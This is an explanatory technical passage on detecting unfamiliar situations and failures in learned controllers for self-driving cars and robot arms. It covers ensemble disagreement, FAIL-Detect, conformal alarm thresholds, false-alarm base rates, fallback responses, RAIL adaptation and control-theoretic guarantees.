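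In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used a driving simulator to test whether a controller's confidence could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the warning signal four seconds before it. A single network's rating of its own plan did not predict the crashes. One likely reason is that the car always follows a plan the network rates highly, so the rating tends to be high even when the network is wrong.

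### Disagreement among several networks

Disagreement between networks was a more useful warning. Filos and colleagues trained an ensemble, which is a group of networks of the same design. Each started from different random parameters and learned from its own random sample of the recordings. Networks trained this way are pushed towards similar answers in situations with many recordings, but in situations with none, their answers depend on the random start and tend to differ.

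Each network k estimates qₖ(y|x), the likelihood that an expert in scene x would follow the plan y, which is a path for the next few seconds. The alarm signal is the variance of the logarithm of this likelihood across the networks:

u(y) = Varₖ[log qₖ(y|x)]

The same ensemble can also choose the plan. The method's pessimistic version scores each plan by the network that rates it lowest, and then picks the plan with the best of these lowest scores, while also taking the destination into account. An invented example with three networks shows how this differs from other rules. The car has reached a roundabout, which its training data lacked, and the numbers are log-likelihoods, so higher is better:

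| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight across | −1 | −9 | −9 | −6.3 | −9 |
| Turn sharply | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| Slow down and follow the kerb | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A car with only network 1 would drive straight across the island. Averaging the networks' scores selects the sharp turn, and the pessimistic rule selects the slow path. The slow path has zero variance because all the networks give it the same mediocre score, so an alarm that checks only the chosen plan's variance would not go off.

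To test these rules, Filos and colleagues trained cars on one town in the CARLA simulator, using demonstrations from its rule-based autopilot. They then ran closed-loop tests in kinds of scene that the town did not contain. The table shows the percentage of trips on which the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation:

| Scenes | One network | Most optimistic network | Average | Most pessimistic network |
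|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Busy town | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Hills | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

The optimistic rule also used an ensemble, but it scored each plan by the highest rating any network gave it, and it did no better overall than a single network. So the benefit came from taking disagreement into account, not just from having more networks. The results, with standard errors of up to 23 percentage points, are too variable to show whether averaging or pessimism is better.

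Even the best rule failed on most roundabout trips, because caution helps only if the networks rate at least one suitable plan reasonably well. And if all the networks in an ensemble learn the same shortcut, such as steering by a ditch, their outputs will still agree closely when that shortcut takes the car off another road.

### Learning what success looks like

Robot arm failures are slow to collect and vary widely, which makes it hard to build an alarm the obvious way, by training a classifier on recordings of successes and failures. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show a single controller failing in at least six ways at one simple task, putting a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at various angles or never left the table. They also cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000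 recorded attempts to train its failure classifier.

Their own detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. It calculates a score at each step and raises an alarm if the score is too high. They compared nine ways of calculating the score, including these:

- **Copying a random network.** One network has random parameters that never change. A second network learns to reproduce its outputs on data from successful runs. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs, which tends to grow on unfamiliar data because the second network has not practised there.
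- **Turning observations into noise.** A network learns to convert observations from successful runs into random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to give unusually large numbers, and the score is the sum of their squares. This was the most reliable method overall.
- **Comparing successive plans.** The controller generates 256 possible action sequences at every step, and the score measures how much they differ from those of the step before. This took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the noise method, so the team left it out of the tests on real robots.

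Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold using successful runs that the detector was not trained on. The threshold could be, for example, a level that 95% of those runs never exceed. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

With 19 successful runs, the threshold can be set at the highest of their peak scores. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. With fewer than 19 runs, even the highest peak would be too low to guarantee that rate.

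FAIL-Detect's threshold also changes during the task, because some steps normally have higher scores than others. The threshold is the average score of successful runs at each step, plus a margin wide enough to cover the whole run. Allowing a 5% false-alarm rate at each step separately would produce far too many false alarms over a run. Even a rate of one false alarm per million frames would mean one about every nine hours on a car that checks thirty frames a second.

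The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Xu and colleagues therefore measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. Guessing gives 50%. When they chose the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. If 5% of successes triggered an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching 57% of failures. An engineer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

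The guarantee also stops applying when conditions change, which is when an alarm is most needed. In one test, a robot that had learned mainly from flat towels had to fold a crumpled one with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another, it wiped up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. With thresholds set using familiar conditions, most of the detectors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successful runs were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions can help, but a team can collect those runs only for changes it already knows about.

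On average, most of the learned detectors raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended. That leaves time to stop the robot, but the alarm does not always come before the failure. In the published examples, the score jumped when a nut slipped from the gripper or when the arms dropped a hammer. An alarm at that moment can keep a robot from continuing with an empty hand, but an alarm at the moment of impact would be useless in a car. The learned scores also sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, instead of the camera images, so a detector can learn shortcuts too.

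### Why most alarms are false

An unfamiliar situation often does no harm. When Xu and colleagues raised a simulated robot's camera by 10 centimetres partway through a task with a drink can, the robot still succeeded in 84% of 2,000 runs. A perfect detector of the camera change would have raised an alarm in every run, including the 84% that succeeded.

Rare failures make the problem worse, even for a detector that responds only to signs of failure. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the detector catches and f the share of successful runs in which it raises a false alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

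dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Take an invented detector that catches 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over 100,000 runs, it would give these results:

| Failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 5,000 | 0.02% |

The first row matches the can task before the camera moved, when the controller failed in 2% of runs. The detector is equally good in every row, but a larger share of its alarms are false when the controller fails less often. An operator who has checked fifty consecutive false alarms may pay little attention to the next alarm.

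The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Setting a threshold that guarantees this rate requires at least 1,100 successful runs under the same conditions, by the same reasoning as for the 19 runs. A stricter threshold would also miss more failures.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the controller does in response. A car could slow down slightly on 5% of its trips without much inconvenience. If each false alarm instead sent a request to a remote person, a service with half a million trips a week would generate about 25,000 unnecessary requests each week.

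### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Slowing down is often the best first response because it gives the sensors and software more time and makes any collision less severe. Whether the car can stop in time depends on its speed and how early the warning comes. A car braking at a deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v. With firm but not emergency braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres a second (72 kilometres per hour). A warning four seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle gives it 80 metres, which is just enough. At 30 metres a second, the same warning gives it 120 metres, but it needs 150.

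Stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and one that stops in a fast freeway lane may be hit from behind. A stopped car can also block an ambulance. In rising floodwater or near a fire, the passengers may need the car to keep moving. A walking robot may fall if its motors stop mid-step, and an arm that releases its grip may drop a heavy object on someone. The controller therefore needs a planned response, such as driving slowly to the hard shoulder or lowering the object before stopping. That response also depends on correctly recognising the shoulder or the surface below.

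A simpler controller can take over if it needs less information about the scene. For instance, a rule that brakes for any solid object measured by radar works without identifying the object. But if the simpler controller uses the same camera and detection software as the learned one, the same errors may affect both.

A person can understand many situations that no software was designed for, but needs time to do so. A safety driver who has been idle for an hour may need more than four seconds. Remote staff may also lose their connection or receive too many requests at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

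### Restricting where the machine operates

A company can also avoid some unfamiliar situations by narrowing the operational design domain, for example to city streets, speeds up to 65 kilometres an hour and no snow. The software can check most of these conditions against a map and a weather forecast before the trip starts. California's regulator imposed a similar limit when it banned Waymo from freeways.

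However, the limits have to be conditions that people can name and check, and these don't match the edges of the training data. A car can meet an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, on a permitted street on a sunny day. Even if snow is outside the domain, the forecast may miss it, so the car still needs a response when snow starts to fall. Restrictions also limit data collection in the excluded conditions, and the company will need that data if it wants to lift the restrictions later.

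For a robot arm, the same approach might mean a fixed table, a list of permitted objects and a fence that keeps people out. This is practical in a factory but much less so in a home.

### Adapting during use

A controller that detects an unfamiliar situation can also learn from it. Filos and colleagues extended their driving method so that the car requests a plan from an expert whenever the variance across its networks exceeds a threshold. The car follows the expert's plan, stores it and updates its networks. This resembles DAgger, but the expert provides a plan only when the variance is high. In the hardest simulated scenes, success rose as the car received more demonstrations.

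The expert in that test was the simulator's autopilot, which answers instantly, so the result does not show that a person could respond in time. Filos and colleagues also note that the method may need many demonstrations and that the networks can forget earlier skills as they learn new ones.

RAIL, the framework of Yoon and Seo, adapts without an expert. Its alarm estimates how common the current state was in the training data, using two statistical models. One describes the expert recordings, and the other describes the cheaper extra ones. The alarm signal is the average of the two estimates:

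κ(s) = (p_E(s) + p_S(s))/2

RAIL starts updating the controller only when κ has stayed below 0.4 for more than 20 steps, because the controller may cope with a brief disturbance on its own. Waiting for this alarm gave better results overall than updating constantly, and cut training time by about 54%.

Yoon and Seo tested RAIL on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, with random noise added to each robot's state. Much of its robustness came from the varied recordings used before any adaptation. These are the scores at the highest noise level without adaptation, where 0 is the level of random actions and 100 is the level of the expert:

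| Simulated robot | Behaviour cloning | RAIL, extra recordings of fairly good runs only | RAIL, extra recordings of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10.5 | 12.6 | 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.0 | 5.9 | 49.6 |
| Walker2d | 1.3 | 11.3 | 48.6 |
| Ant | 5.6 | 3.3 | 38.7 |

The recordings of all kinds included random actions. Poor runs apparently helped because they reached states that better runs did not. RAIL improved further when it adapted, but random noise is a mild form of novelty, since the robot, the ground and the task all stayed the same.

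RAIL assumes that the extra recordings include states the expert did not visit and cover them fairly evenly. It also assumes covariate shift in the strict sense, where the distribution of inputs changes but the right action for each input does not. After a change such as refitting a camera in a different position, RAIL's second network would still favour actions that were right for the camera's old position.

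The delay is another obstacle outside a simulator. At ten decisions a second, 20 steps take two seconds, and the robot must survive them before it can start to learn. Each update also produces an untested controller. If the cars in a fleet adapted separately, there would soon be thousands of different controllers, so a company might prefer to collect the new data and test one update before sending it to every car.

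### What a guarantee covers

Gahlawat and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee instead of an alarm. The adaptive controller beneath their learned one works in three steps:

1. It predicts the machine's movement from a model.
2. It compares the prediction with the real movement and attributes the difference to disturbances and errors in the model.
3. It smooths this estimate, to avoid reacting to rapid fluctuations, and adds an action that cancels it.

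The average distance between the machine's path and the expert's provably never exceeds the sum of two limits, one for copying errors and one for disturbances, which engineers can calculate in advance. With n demonstrations, the limit for copying errors shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, so going from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations cuts it by about 85%. More demonstrations do not reduce the limit for disturbances.

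A simplified example shows where such a limit comes from. Let e be a car's distance from its intended path, and suppose that the controller removes errors at a rate λ while a disturbance d pushes the car sideways:

rate of change of e = −λe + d

If d never exceeds D, the error settles at no more than D/λ. With λ = 0.5 per second and a crosswind that pushes the car sideways by at most 0.1 metres per second, the car stays within 20 centimetres of its path once any initial error has decayed.

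The guarantee of Gahlawat and colleagues covers more complicated machines and partly random disturbances, but it also requires engineers to know in advance how large the disturbances and model errors can be, and how quickly the machine returns to its path under the expert's control. The model must be accurate on the expert's own runs. Training also compares how the learner's and the expert's actions change when the state changes slightly. A formula can supply this information about the expert, but an ordinary recording of a human driver does not contain it.

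The test used a simulated machine described by four numbers and 20 demonstrations from an expert that was a formula. In 100 test runs with disturbances, the learned controller alone became unstable, while the combined system stayed close to the expert's path. The machine was easy to correct because the controller could act directly on each of the four numbers, whereas a car cannot push itself sideways.

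The guarantee fails if the real disturbance is larger than D. It also does not apply if the value of λ is wrong, as it would be on ice if turning the wheel no longer brought the car back to its path. A child who runs into the road may not disturb the car's motion at all, so the car could stay within 20 centimetres of its intended path, as guaranteed, and still hit the child. The equation does not represent people or include any test of whether the path should change.
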